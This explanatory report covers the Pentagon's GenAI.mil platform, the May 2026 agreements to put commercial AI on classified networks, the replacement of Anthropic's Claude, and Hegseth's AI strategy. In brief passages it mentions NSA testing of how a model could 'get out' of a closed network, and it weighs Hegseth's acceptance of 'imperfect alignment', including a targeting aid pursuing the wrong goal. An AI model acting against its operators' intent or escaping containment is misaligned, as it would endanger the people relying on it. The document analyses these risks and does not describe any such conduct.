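# GenAI.mil and the Pentagon's "AI-first fighting force" strategy

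## What GenAI.mil is and how it grew

GenAI.mil is the website through which the United States Department of Defense gives its staff commercial generative AI, software that produces text, computer code or images from typed requests. It opened on 9 December 2025 to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. At first it offered only Google's Gemini for Government. Since 31 August 2026 staff have also had ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot made for the military, and Grok for Government, which is branded Starshield AI and runs on the Grok models of Elon Musk's company xAI.

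People use the platform for unclassified work, much of it clerical. They summarize regulations, draft contract papers and memos, and prepare briefings for their superiors. The Trump administration has described the platform in grander terms. At the launch, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth spoke of "pushing all of our chips in on artificial intelligence as a fighting force," according to DefenseScoop's *DOD initiates large-scale rollout of commercial AI models and emerging agentic tools* (2025). The administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War, though only an act of Congress can change the legal name.

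Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) reports that unnamed officials at both the Pentagon and OpenAI said they did not want the models on GenAI.mil used for combat. OpenAI also thought ChatGPT was a poor fit for combat because it needs a steady connection and a lot of computing power. Commanders who choose targets and follow operations on screen use a different system, Palantir's Maven Smart System.

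### Who is in charge

Hegseth sets the direction for GenAI.mil, one of seven "pace-setting projects" in the department-wide AI strategy he issued in January 2026. Emil Michael, who serves under him as under secretary for research and engineering and as the Pentagon's chief technology officer, unveiled the platform. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs it day to day under Cameron Stanley, the chief digital and AI officer. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed the CDAO the "Super Intelligence Office" but kept its mission and programs, according to Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026).

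The CDAO, which now answers to Michael, originally reported directly to Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, who ordered its creation in December 2021. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD’s Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* attributes that arrangement to her wish for an "empowered" office. In 2025 the department moved the CDAO under research and engineering, one level further from the top. Some analysts warned that the move could bury the department's AI work. Andrew Mapes, the CDAO's acting second-in-command, argued in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the move helped, because his staff no longer had to run their own business office and could spend their time getting tools to users. Mapes was defending his own office, but the CDAO did release GenAI.mil within months of the move.

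The War Department (2025) said in its launch announcement that a small internal team, the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, was behind GenAI.mil.

### Models, agents and security grades

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. A model may lose that status within months, so a platform that offers frontier models has to keep replacing them. The models on GenAI.mil are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. Their output reads well whether or not it is true, which is the main reason a person has to check it.

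In technical use, an agent is usually an AI model that carries out a task in several steps without a person prompting it at each one. People on GenAI.mil use the word more loosely. In *Gemini for Government*, Kelly (2026), the Google executive in charge of federal sales, gives the examples of an agent that drafts nominations for employee awards and one that breaks a large goal into a checklist with dates. Such an agent may be little more than a saved set of instructions, though it is still useful.

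Impact Levels are the department's grades for how sensitive the data on a cloud system may be. GenAI.mil operates at Impact Level 5 (IL5), which covers controlled unclassified information. Oliverio (2026), in *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform*, defines this as sensitive material that is not classified but still needs particular safeguards. A personnel file or a contractor's price list might fall under it. IL6 is for secret data, and "IL7" is a semi-official label for the most highly classified systems. The agreements that the Pentagon made with technology companies in May 2026 cover those higher levels.

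No system may run on a department network without an authorization to operate, a formal security approval. A former defense official who had taken part in such tests told Nextgov that the process of getting a frontier model ready for GenAI.mil is "arduous." Engineers have to find the computing power, keep track of who the users are and what each may see, gather the data the model will draw on, and guess what users will ask for. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, builds this closed environment, while the National Security Agency looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

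The closed environment also determines where the data goes. Google Cloud (2025) promised never to train its public models on what the department's staff type or upload, and OpenAI made the same promise in *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026). These promises cover the companies' training, not what the department itself may do with the record of its employees' questions.

### What a user can do

A user needs a common access card (the military's chip ID card) and a computer on the department's unclassified network. Lopez (2025) reported in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool* that in the first days the screen showed the Gemini chat page, a green banner across the top with rules on what people may share, and a reminder to double-check every answer.

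Chat is the simplest function. The user types a question or an instruction, then asks for changes to the reply. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) lists the others: uploading files, getting answers from them, searching the web, "deep research," and saved conversations that users can return to.

Answers from a user's own files rely on retrieval-augmented generation. The software searches the uploaded documents for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Web search works in much the same way, except that the passages come from Google Search. The War Department said at the launch that this grounding "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations," meaning false statements that a model presents as fact, but it published no measurement with the claim. Some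 reduction is plausible because a model with the right passage has less need to guess, but the search can pick the wrong passage and the model can misread the right one.

In deep research, the user asks a broad question, and the software runs many searches over several rounds and then writes a longer report.

In March 2026 the Pentagon added Agent Designer, a Google tool that lets staff build agents without programming by describing what they want in plain English. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon says employees can create their own ‘custom AI assistants’* (2026) relayed the department's examples: an operator who generates after-action reports, an analyst who turns images into memos, and a comptroller (a budget official) who builds an application to go through financial data. Users can share an agent with their team. According to Google Cloud, an agent can also start on a schedule or in response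 to an event, and its builder can inspect and approve the steps beforehand. Staff could also use eight ready-made agents for jobs like summarizing meeting notes and drawing up budgets, according to Engadget's *Google to Provide Pentagon with Gemini-powered AI agents*. One of them compares a proposed action with the national defense strategy.

### From a question to a finished document

These functions can be used together to draft a statement of work, the part of a contract that sets out what the supplier must do, by when and to what standard. A laboratory director at the Defense Logistics Agency, which buys and stores the military's supplies, used generative AI to cut the time for drafting such documents "from weeks to hours," department officials told Nextgov (*Pentagon adds Google’s latest model to GenAI.mil as usage soars*, 2026). The officials did not describe the director's steps, but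 the platform's functions suggest how a similar job would go.

Suppose a manager in such a laboratory wants to replace old testing equipment. She logs in with her card, opens Gemini and checks the banner to see what she may enter. She may enter the supplier's price list but not a classified test result. She uploads the statement of work from the last purchase, the technical specification for the new equipment and the agency's purchasing handbook.

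She first asks which rules in the handbook apply when the supplier also installs the equipment. The software finds the relevant passages and the model answers from them. She checks the handbook to confirm that the rules are there, then asks for a checklist of everything the new document has to contain. Next, she has the model pull the key terms out of the old statement of work, such as delivery dates, warranty and acceptance tests. Google Cloud advertised both checklists and term extraction at the launch.

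The files don't show what has changed in the market since the last purchase, but a web search or a deep research report can give her a first idea of what suppliers now sell and which technical standards are current. She then asks for a full draft that follows the layout of the old document and covers each item on the checklist. She finds the section on installation vague and asks the model to specify who does what on which day. After two or three rounds of revision, the document looks finished.

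The risk is that the draft looks finished. If the agency has changed a rule since it issued the handbook, the draft will repeat the old rule with no sign that it is out of date, because the model worked from the file she gave it. If the old contract allowed ninety days for delivery and the new equipment takes twice as long, the ninety days may well remain in the new text. So she checks the dates, figures and rule numbers against the originals, then sends the document to the contracting and legal staff who would have reviewed it anyway. The software saves her the reading and the first draft, but she still has to do the checking, and how much time she gains depends on how well she already knew the subject.

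If she buys equipment often, she can describe the procedure to Agent Designer and save the result as an agent. Her colleagues can then use the agent with their own files, but it will include any mistakes she made in the instructions.

### The chatbots that came before

The military had its own chatbots before GenAI.mil. The Air Force Research Laboratory had developed NIPRGPT, named after NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network. There were also CamoGPT and AskSage, and each service had its own rules about who could use what. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward* that James Mazol, Michael's deputy, later called the early tools "homebrew, bespoke models." The phrase is dismissive and comes from the people who replaced those tools, but it describes a real difference. The services had been building and adapting their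 own tools, while the new platform would run the companies' own products in a secure environment.

Some of the groundwork dated from the previous administration. Task Force Lima had studied where generative AI might be useful to the department, and closed in December 2024. The Rapid Capabilities Cell then ran trials of the uses the task force had identified, according to the CDAO's *AI Rapid Capabilities Cell* page.

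By July 2025 the department had separate contracts with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI for what it called frontier AI projects. The contracts gave it access to the leading American models, but it did not yet have a platform where ordinary civilian and military staff could use them.

### Launch and spread through the services

GenAI.mil launched on 9 December 2025, when Michael told a conference in Washington that every employee would have AI on the desktop by the end of the week. A pop-up window invited Pentagon staff to try the new tool, and some suspected it was a test of whether they would click on a strange link. Posters in the corridors and an email from Hegseth confirmed that the tool was real. "I expect every member of the department to log in," he wrote, and he told them to work the tool into their routines immediately.

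Gemini was the only model on the site, and officials said the other three companies would follow. By the end of the month, the War Department had signed an agreement to add xAI's models.

The Marine Corps declared GenAI.mil its preferred system in January 2026, and the Army, Air Force and Space Force soon followed with their own announcements. The Navy made it the "mandated platform" for its users. DefenseScoop's *5 out of 6 military branches have elevated GenAI.mil* found that by early February only the Coast Guard had not joined them. The Coast Guard, which belongs to the Department of Homeland Security, was working on its own tool, Ask Hamilton, though its personnel could reportedly also open GenAI.mil from their work devices.

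The Air Force began shutting down its older chatbot, NIPRGPT, while the Army let its people keep the models they already had. DefenseScoop also reported that users and experts worried about data leaks and about how little training and testing had come before Hegseth's order. The department said little in reply.

### New tools and a changing line-up

On 9 February 2026 OpenAI and the Pentagon announced that ChatGPT would join the platform. Officials had promised in December to add Anthropic's Claude as well, but the company and the Pentagon disagreed over contract terms. Anthropic wanted to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the model for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic and labeled it a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued on 9 March, the day before Agent Designer came out. DefenseScoop's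 *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* reported that a federal district judge ruled against the Pentagon's actions in late August. Claude was still missing when the platform's line-up grew that month.

GenAI.mil remained essentially a Google product through the spring and most of the summer. In April the department added two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.0 Flash, as Salcedo (2026) reported on the 27th in *New Google Gemini Models Added to Pentagon AI Portal, US Says*. Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached Google's commercial customers in February, and Karen Dahut, the company's head of public-sector sales, put the military's lag at eight weeks. She attributed the short lag to Google's practice of securing its ordinary cloud with software. Some competitors keep government customers in physically separate data centers, which in her view slows approval.

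GAMECHANGER was a search engine for more than 50,000 defense policy documents, which staff had used to find out which of the department's many rules applied to them. On 26 June the CDAO (2026) closed the separate application and opened a trial version of the same search inside GenAI.mil, beginning with Gemini. It planned to release the full version later in the summer. The laboratory manager with her handbook had to know which document to upload, but with the built-in search a user can ask the question first and learn from the answer which document applies.

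ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government both became available on GenAI.mil on 31 August. Some trade press reports had listed them among the platform's tools months earlier, probably because the agreements were already public. The Department of War's release on ChatGPT Mil listed chat, files, projects and "custom GPTs," OpenAI's equivalent of saved assistants. A person familiar with OpenAI's work told DefenseScoop that staff could use custom GPTs for repetitive jobs such as travel forms, and that projects keep the files and conversations for a long piece of work in one place. ChatGPT Mil launched with GPT-5.4 Terra, and 5.6 Terra was due soon after. The department says Grok for Government lets users choose between fast and more deliberate modes of answering, and stores working methods as reusable "playbooks."

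The products on these lists are much alike. Each offers chat, file storage, and some way to save a procedure. An official who spoke to Nextgov preferred Gemini for searching and ChatGPT for work with text, and thought people should choose for themselves. The department also wanted to avoid depending on one supplier. Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, suggested that staff could now get a second and a third opinion. That is sensible up to a point. When two models disagree, the user has a reason to look again, but models trained on much the same text can also make the same mistake.

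GenAI.mil does not appear to have added a fourth company's model between October and early December 2026. In September, Mazol said the department would put frontier models on its secret and top-secret networks. At the same conference, Stanley was more worried about computing power, which he said was short across the industry. He wanted the department to match model size to the task so that simple requests do not use up the largest models' capacity.

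### Training and the GenAI.mil task force

The department offers free live and on-demand courses on each of the three products, and Google holds training sessions and office hours with the CDAO. Such courses teach people how to operate the software, but they are less good at showing a logistics officer, for example, which of her own tasks it could take over. The CDAO set up a separate team to do that.

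The Pentagon announced the GenAI.mil Task Force on 20 May 2026 as a 180-day pilot program, which would put its end in mid-November. Collins (2026) reported in *Pentagon Establishes Task Force to Accelerate GenAI.mil Adoption* that its leaders were Captain Anthony McHugh of the Air Force, an analyst, and Captain Ryan Hetrick of the Army, who had worked on AI at U.S. Cyber Command. The task force was meant to place technical experts inside operational units, where they would watch how a unit worked, find the steps that an AI model could handle, and build the agents on site with the people who would use them.

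The first known postings were at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, with the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps. Michael's office wrote on LinkedIn that the teams were there to cut workflows from days to minutes. It is unclear whether they succeeded, because *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon's AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) does not identify the workflows or give before-and-after times. The task force also placed first among 57 teams in a military software-building contest, according to Hetrick, and worked with the White House group responsible for the soccer World Cup.

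The CDAO also sent trainers farther away. On 21 July, one of its officers, an Air Force captain, was at Pearl Harbor teaching Pacific Fleet sailors to build agents.

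## The May 2026 agreements and the classified networks

GenAI.mil runs on the Pentagon's unclassified network. Intelligence reports, war plans and much other material that officers would like AI to help with are on separate classified networks, and nobody may simply copy them to the unclassified one. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with technology companies to put their AI on the classified networks.

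### Eight companies in one day

The morning's press release named seven companies: Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Reflection and SpaceX. Hours later, Michael's office posted on X that Oracle had joined them. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) reported that the eight companies' AI was now approved for secret (IL6) and the most highly classified (IL7) networks.

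A later version of the War Department's release, *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, called all eight "frontier artificial intelligence companies," a label that fits OpenAI better than Oracle. On CNBC that morning, Michael more usefully sorted them into makers of proprietary models, companies offering what he called open source, and infrastructure providers such as Microsoft and AWS.

OpenAI makes the models behind ChatGPT, Google makes Gemini, and SpaceX, which owns xAI, makes Grok. None of the three companies publishes the weights of its current flagship models. Weights are the billions of numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Google also belongs in the infrastructure group because it rents out computing power.

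The chipmaker NVIDIA also publishes a family of models called Nemotron, and Reflection is a young company backed by NVIDIA. These two account for the "open source" on Michael's list, which he described as a new effort for the department. "Open-weight" is more exact, since the developer publishes the weights and anyone with enough computing power can run the model. This is useful on a classified network because once the department has its own copy, the developer cannot switch it off or alter it from outside, though it can stop improving the model.

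Microsoft, AWS and Oracle mainly supply the data centers and the software for running other companies' models. Oracle (2026) offered the department infrastructure to "build, deploy, and scale any model." The company says it has ten cloud regions, or groups of data centers, dedicated to the US government and its customers. Its services are available at classification levels up to top secret and for special access programs, which the department closes even to most people with a top-secret clearance. Oracle also builds AI into the business software it sells.

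A Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that some of the companies with agreements were already on contract while others were still finalizing the details. The department did not announce when any of the models would be available or what it would pay. Such details are hard to get, and The Intercept had to sue to see records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026).

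Approval also does not mean the products were already in use. Officials wrote in the release that the companies "will provide resources to deploy" them on both kinds of network. So on 1 May the department had a list of willing suppliers, but most of the technical work was probably still ahead.

### How a model reaches a network without internet

When someone uses ChatGPT at home, the question goes over the internet to a model in a distant data center, and the answer comes back the same way. A question asked on a secret network may not leave that network, so the model has to be installed there, with the data. For example, a fleet's logistics officer who wants to ask which ships are short of spare parts would need a model on the secret network if the readiness reports that contain the answer are secret.

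Running a model on a classified network requires powerful chips in a data center authorized to hold secret material, which few companies besides the large cloud providers have. The model's maker hands over the weights and the software that runs them. Technicians then carry the files into the classified network on storage media they have checked for malicious code, or send them through a gateway that inspects them. After that, the model runs with no connection to its maker, so OpenAI would not see what the logistics officer asks. The data center's chips also limit how many officers can use the model at once, because the department cannot borrow spare capacity from the commercial cloud on a busy day. Stanley's worry about scarce computing power is therefore more serious here than on the unclassified side.

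The new system then needs an authorization to operate. The official who signs it accepts the risk for the department, so he will want to know how the whole system behaves, including the model, the software around it, the logins and the records of who asked what. Testers look for known flaws, connections that should not exist, and ways a user could reach data above his clearance. Using a data center already approved for secret material shortens the job, because the testers can accept its buildings, power supply and encryption as they stand and concentrate on what the new system adds. This gives model makers good reason to work through AWS or Microsoft, and it probably explains why half the companies on the May list run clouds.

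The people who install, monitor and repair a model on a classified network need security clearances. An engineer who helped build the model cannot log in from her desk in San Francisco when it starts giving strange answers. Her company needs cleared staff in a secure room, or it has to leave the work to the cloud provider or a contractor such as Palantir. This puts a start-up with few cleared employees at a disadvantage, however good its model is.

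At this point the logistics officer's chatbot has no data about his ships, so engineers still have to connect it to the readiness reports. The software can use the same retrieval method as on GenAI.mil, but the permissions are harder to get right. A secret clearance does not entitle an officer to read every secret file. If the search includes files he isn't allowed to read, the model can include a passage from one in its answer without his noticing. Old or badly labeled records also cause problems. Mapes, the CDAO's second-in-command, told Federal News Network that none of the department's AI would succeed "if we don't have our own data house in order."

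A company can update a model on the open internet overnight, but on a classified network technicians have to bring in and test each new version, as they did the original. The officer may be using a model that commercial customers have already replaced. The model also cannot search the public web. It can draw only on its training and the data on the network, so it may have this morning's data on the fleet's pumps but year-old information about the company that makes them.

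### How long approval takes

According to one press report, the department has cut the time it takes to approve a commercial model for classified networks from 18 months to under three. The department does not seem to have published the application and approval dates needed to check this, but a few cases give an idea of the pace.

ChatGPT took much longer to reach GenAI.mil, which is unclassified. OpenAI announced it in February, and it launched nearly seven months later, at the end of August. Defense One's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026) described months of security testing. The launch had also slipped, since Kelley and Konkel's *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’* (2026) had reported in mid-June that it was only weeks away. The comparison is rough, because a public announcement is not an application for approval and a shortage of chips could have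 caused some of the delay. Gemini 3.1 Pro took only eight weeks in the spring, by Google's count, but it was a new version of a product staff already used.

The replacement of Anthropic's Claude gives some indication of how long it takes to bring a new model into use on the classified networks. President Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's products on 27 February. More than three months later, the department was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI to replace Claude on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). By 10 September, Michael had said that the work on Maven moved to other models "months ago." Some of the replacements therefore probably went from the start of the search to daily use in four or five months, including both engineering and approval. All three companies had a head start, because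 they had held contracts with the department since July 2025.

A security approval in under three months is plausible for a well-known supplier using an already approved data center, especially when the secretary of defense wants it done, but it may not be typical. On 23 October the Army opened Project Gatekeeper, a program to speed up the security accreditation of software that companies want to sell to it. Mitchell (2026), in *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*, reported that AI models would soon help with the testing. The Army would have had less reason to set up the program if ordinary suppliers were already getting approved in a few weeks.

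### Whether the agreements extend GenAI.mil

People often describe the May agreements as extending GenAI.mil to classified networks, and there are grounds for doing so. In his January strategy, Hegseth promised the platform at all classification levels, and Mapes said in the spring that the department planned to add models at every level. Breaking Defense presented the agreements as building on the unclassified site.

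In its 1 May release, the War Department described putting the companies' "capabilities" on classified networks, but it did not announce a classified version of GenAI.mil. Officials cited GenAI.mil separately as proof that the department was adopting AI quickly, noting that 1.3 million people had used it in five months. The release ties the agreements to all three branches of the strategy: warfighting, intelligence and enterprise operations (the department's office work). GenAI.mil currently falls mostly under the last.

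Of the eight companies, only Google, OpenAI and SpaceX have a chatbot on GenAI.mil. ChatGPT and Grok arrived there four months after the agreements, and DefenseScoop reported, based on the department's announcements, that both had cleared IL5, a security level for unclassified systems. According to Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, the department uses commercial frontier models both on classified systems and on GenAI.mil, but the suppliers, deployment methods and security levels differ.

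The difference affects how people use the models. Anyone with the right access card can open GenAI.mil and ask a question. On a classified network, an analyst may instead use a model built into a specialized program, where it summarizes reports the program has gathered. Another of the seven pace-setting projects, Agent Network, is meant to put AI agents into command-and-control systems like Maven. Under the May agreements, the models could support that project without GenAI.mil. They could also be available through GenAI.mil on the secret network, as the strategy foresees.

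### What was running by December 2026

The Pentagon already used a frontier model, Claude, on classified networks before the May agreements, as part of Palantir's Maven toolkit. By September other companies' models had replaced it there. Michael told reporters that Maven's users had tried Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT. In October Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on CBS that the department now used models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models such as NVIDIA's Nemotron (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). He added that people who build AI applications choose among them.

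Four of the eight companies have models in use at the department, though Sankar did not say which models run on secret networks and which on top-secret ones. Microsoft, AWS and Oracle would be less visible in any case, because their role is hosting. There is no sign so far of a Reflection model in classified use. The department may have good reasons not to publish a full list, since an opponent who knows which model an intelligence unit uses can study that model's weaknesses.

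As of early December, the department does not appear to have announced that GenAI.mil had opened on SIPRNet, its secret network, or JWICS, its top-secret one. In September, nearly five months after the agreements, Mazol promised to "proliferate frontier models" on both networks and in the special access programs, according to Harper. Some models were already running on classified systems, so he presumably meant that many more people would get them. An officer whose unit works in Maven can ask a frontier model about secret material, but the laboratory manager still cannot use GenAI.mil for her classified test result.

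### Michael's case for several suppliers

The department made the agreements partly to avoid vendor lock-in, in which a customer cannot easily leave a supplier. It was close to that position until early 2026, because Claude was the only AI model authorized for classified use, according to Fortune (2026). Michael recalled telling Hegseth about this and described "a whoa moment for the whole leadership" when they saw that they had no alternative.

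He has since given several reasons for spreading the work. In May, plainly referring to Anthropic, he said on CNBC that it was "irresponsible to be reliant on any one partner," because the partner might not want to work on the department's terms. In September he told reporters that relying on one model would have been a mistake even without the quarrel, because that model might have fallen behind. The lead in the industry changes every month, he said, and maybe every week. He also thought that models have different strengths. He said users of Maven liked the newer ChatGPT "a lot better" than Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than both.

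The danger of falling behind is the best of these reasons because it does not depend on who was right about the contract. Nobody can know which company will have the strongest model in two years, and a department that has already approved three or four companies can move its work to whichever leads. But an alternative is only useful on a classified network if someone has installed it, tested it and connected it to the data, so a supplier still finalizing its terms offers little protection in an emergency.

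Michael's remark about Maven's users is weaker evidence, because he oversaw the change and has reason to say it went well. The department told its people in March to stop using Claude, so some of them were probably comparing a new version of ChatGPT with a Claude model that was several months old. A fair trial would give the same tasks to current versions of both. If the department has run one, it has not published the results.

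His principle that it is dangerous to be without the leading model is also hard to reconcile with the department's ban on Anthropic, which may have that model. Breaking Defense noted in May that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the ban. Mythos was not yet public and was reputed to be unusually good at cyber operations. If the report is right, at least one part of the department thought the approved suppliers had nothing as good for the purpose.

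Using several suppliers also has drawbacks. Each model needs its own testing, updates and share of scarce chips, and staff have to learn where each one goes wrong. Two or three well-integrated models may be more useful to the department than eight partly installed ones.

The arrangement also gives companies less power to set conditions. Anthropic had some bargaining power when Claude was the only model available, but a department with several suppliers can turn to another company if one objects to a particular use. The War Department release describes all eight agreements as covering "lawful operational use." Michael sees the department's stronger position as a large part of the benefit, though it also gives people who want companies to hold to firmer limits a reason to worry.

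The search favored small companies less than first seemed likely. In April, Stone (2026) reported in *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* that defense start-ups were suddenly getting calls from generals and investors. Three weeks later, the department's list had seven large companies and one start-up.

### The move away from Claude

Replacing Claude is the closest thing to an experiment on how locked in the department had been. *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic technology* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reported the president's order and Hegseth's supply-chain label on the same day in February. The Pentagon had six months to phase out Anthropic's models.

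Some units stopped using Claude. On 20 March, about two weeks after the department's letter to Anthropic, a Marine Corps colonel said that his service would not use Claude in Maven. Rozouvan and Barton (2026), in *US Marine Corps will not be using Claude AI LLMs*, quoted him as citing the department's guidance. Units can stop using a tool as soon as they are instructed to, but finding another that does the same work takes longer.

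Scientific American reported that removing Claude was difficult because engineers had built it into various systems and had to remove each connection separately. Any replacement then had to pass security reviews before it could be used on a classified system. One expert told the magazine that software changes inside the Pentagon can be "excruciating," and that even installing Microsoft Office takes months.

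If a program uses Claude to summarize intelligence reports under fixed headings, an engineer can switch it to another model in an afternoon, but the new model may shorten the reports differently, leave out a heading, or refuse a request that Claude accepted. The team then has to rewrite its instructions and compare the new results with the old ones. Scientific American pointed out that every model fails in its own way. An analyst who had learned over months where Claude tended to make mistakes would have to start again with the new model, and might miss unfamiliar kinds of mistakes in the meantime.

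On 10 September, about two weeks after the six months ended, Michael said that "about 90%" of the work had moved and that the department would finish by the end of the month. He did not explain what the percentage measured, which could be systems, users or the volume of work. The last 10% may well have been the hardest, since teams tend to move the easy things first.

"It's already been replaced," Sankar said on 11 October, and he told CBS that there had been no operational impact. His company, Palantir, had carried out much of the work and sells the software that made it possible. He also said that the freedom to switch models was driving Palantir's commercial growth. He was in a good position to know about Maven, but less so about classified systems that Palantir does not run. The department does not appear to have confirmed that the whole migration is complete. It has had no recent reason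 to reverse the migration, because a federal appeals court upheld the blacklisting on 25 September, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

Both sides of the argument about lock-in can use this history. The department needed a presidential order and more than half a year to leave a single supplier, which is a long time if the supplier has failed in the middle of a war, so Michael was right to be alarmed about that. But the department did leave, and if Sankar is right, operations did not suffer. Lock-in of this kind is difficult and slow to undo, but it can be undone. The conditions were also easier than the ones Michael feared, because the department itself chose to end the relationship and had months to phase the models out, rather than having a model suddenly stop working.

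A second model already running beside Claude would have helped most. The department now seems to have more than one model running in Maven, which is the most solid gain from the affair. If OpenAI withdrew, users could switch to Grok or Gemini without moving their data.

### Palantir and the clouds

In the May release the department promised "an architecture that prevents AI vendor lock," and an official repeated the sentence to DefenseScoop in August, but neither gave details. Engineers usually build such an architecture by putting a layer of software between the models and the rest of the system. The layer holds the connections to the data, checks permissions and passes each question to the model the user has picked. Engineers can then change the model without rebuilding the program.

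In Maven, Palantir owns the software layer that connects the models to commanders. This arrangement makes the department less dependent on any one model maker but more dependent on Palantir. Replacing Palantir would be a far larger job than replacing Claude, because commanders also see their maps, reports and targets through its software. Palantir is not a party to the eight May agreements, and none of them changes the department's dependence on it.

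These connections may matter more than the models. An official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that he or she pays for Claude privately and can do in 20 minutes at home what takes four hours on government systems. The official attributed this more to missing connections than to the quality of the models. Users of GenAI.mil could not link the model to other software or have it work inside an email inbox. That was one person's experience on an unclassified network, but it fits what happened in Maven, where several models could replace Claude once Palantir had connected them.

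The department also depends on whoever owns the data centers. Only four of the eight companies, AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, are large cloud providers, and a model maker without its own classified data centers has to run its product in somebody else's. Running three models in one data center gives users a choice of answers, but an outage there would stop all three. Moving to another provider means copying the data, arranging new approvals and finding available chips. Oracle promises that customers can run any model "without vendor lock-in," but this covers only the choice of model and does not make it easier to leave Oracle.

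Open-weight models could reduce this dependence, because the department can keep its own copies and run them wherever it has the hardware. For now, though, the "open source" on Michael's list comes from NVIDIA and Reflection, which NVIDIA backs. NVIDIA also sells the chips the department would most likely use to run the models.

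## Hegseth's case for speed

GenAI.mil and the models on classified networks are part of a strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026, in a six-page memo to the department's leaders and commanders. Three days later he presented it in a speech at SpaceX's headquarters in Texas. It was the Pentagon's third AI strategy in about four years, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy*, and the aim of an "AI-first" military was familiar. But Hegseth set deadlines, and he was unusually open about the risks he would accept to meet them.

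### The argument

In the Department of War (2026) memo, Hegseth argues roughly as follows:

1. Military AI is a race and will remain one "for the foreseeable future."
2. Private companies set the pace of the race. Their models improve so quickly that a military using versions that are "months or years old" falls behind.
3. The side that learns fastest wins. It gives new tools to its troops, hears within days what went wrong, and sends out a better version before the enemy can adapt.
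4. Therefore "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment."

Hegseth did not define "imperfect alignment." AI researchers use "alignment" for the match between what a model does and what people want it to do, so he may have been accepting models that sometimes do the wrong thing. In government offices the word also means agreement among everyone with a stake in a decision, so he may instead have been complaining about endless coordination. The surrounding sentences, on adoption rates and the time each round of improvement takes, fit either reading. The difference matters because a targeting aid that pursues the wrong goal is much more dangerous than a plan that two offices haven't signed.

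Other officials have repeated the claim that AI is a race. In September, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported that Stanley called a slowdown in AI development "unilateral disarmament." Some people outside the administration agree with part of the case. *Understanding the Pentagon’s push to become an ‘AI-first fighting force’* (Washington Examiner, 2026) quoted Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, as saying it was "long overdue" for the department to have frontier models. She was talking about access to the models, which is easier to defend than the whole strategy.

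Hegseth's point about learning is the best part of his argument, but it also limits his conclusion. An organization learns from a tool only if it can tell when the tool has failed. A unit that receives a new model every month but never counts the models' mistakes doesn't learn much. If learning speed decides the race, the department needs quick and frequent testing rather than less testing.

Hegseth also compared the two risks without estimating either, and he applied his conclusion to everything from office chatbots to drone swarms. A colleague can correct a chatbot's poor memo the next day, but nobody can undo a strike on the wrong building. Hegseth told the Senate Armed Services Committee on 30 April that "AI is not making lethal decisions." That would reduce the danger, but a person relying on a model's faulty advice can still make a lethal mistake.

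### What "AI-first" asks for

Hegseth wrote that an AI-first force has to do more than add AI to its existing work. He argued that leaders should ask how they would have designed a procedure with today's AI, and then rebuild it that way.

Michael (2026), in *On Science and Technology Posture*, told a House subcommittee that the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used to need six to nine months to write an operations order, a document of more than 2,000 pages that tells every part of the corps what to do. With GenAI.mil, nine writers produced a complete one for an exercise in six weeks. Another Pentagon official told the Washington Examiner that the work usually takes nine to twelve months, so the exact time saved is uncertain but probably large.

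Even so, the corps produced the same kind of document as before, only faster. An AI-first staff would start by asking whether commanders need 2,000 pages at all. Perhaps a battalion's officers could query a shared plan that the corps updates daily, and read only the parts that concern them. That would change who writes, who approves and what counts as an order, and the Army would need a lot of time to work it out.

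Hegseth has used the term more loosely. He told the senators that it meant "integrating it at every potential echelon," and the Pentagon official said that more or less everything would come with some AI in it. This is close to what the memo warns against. The emphasis on speed may be partly responsible, since a manager with a deadline can add a chatbot to a procedure in a week but can't redesign the procedure that quickly.

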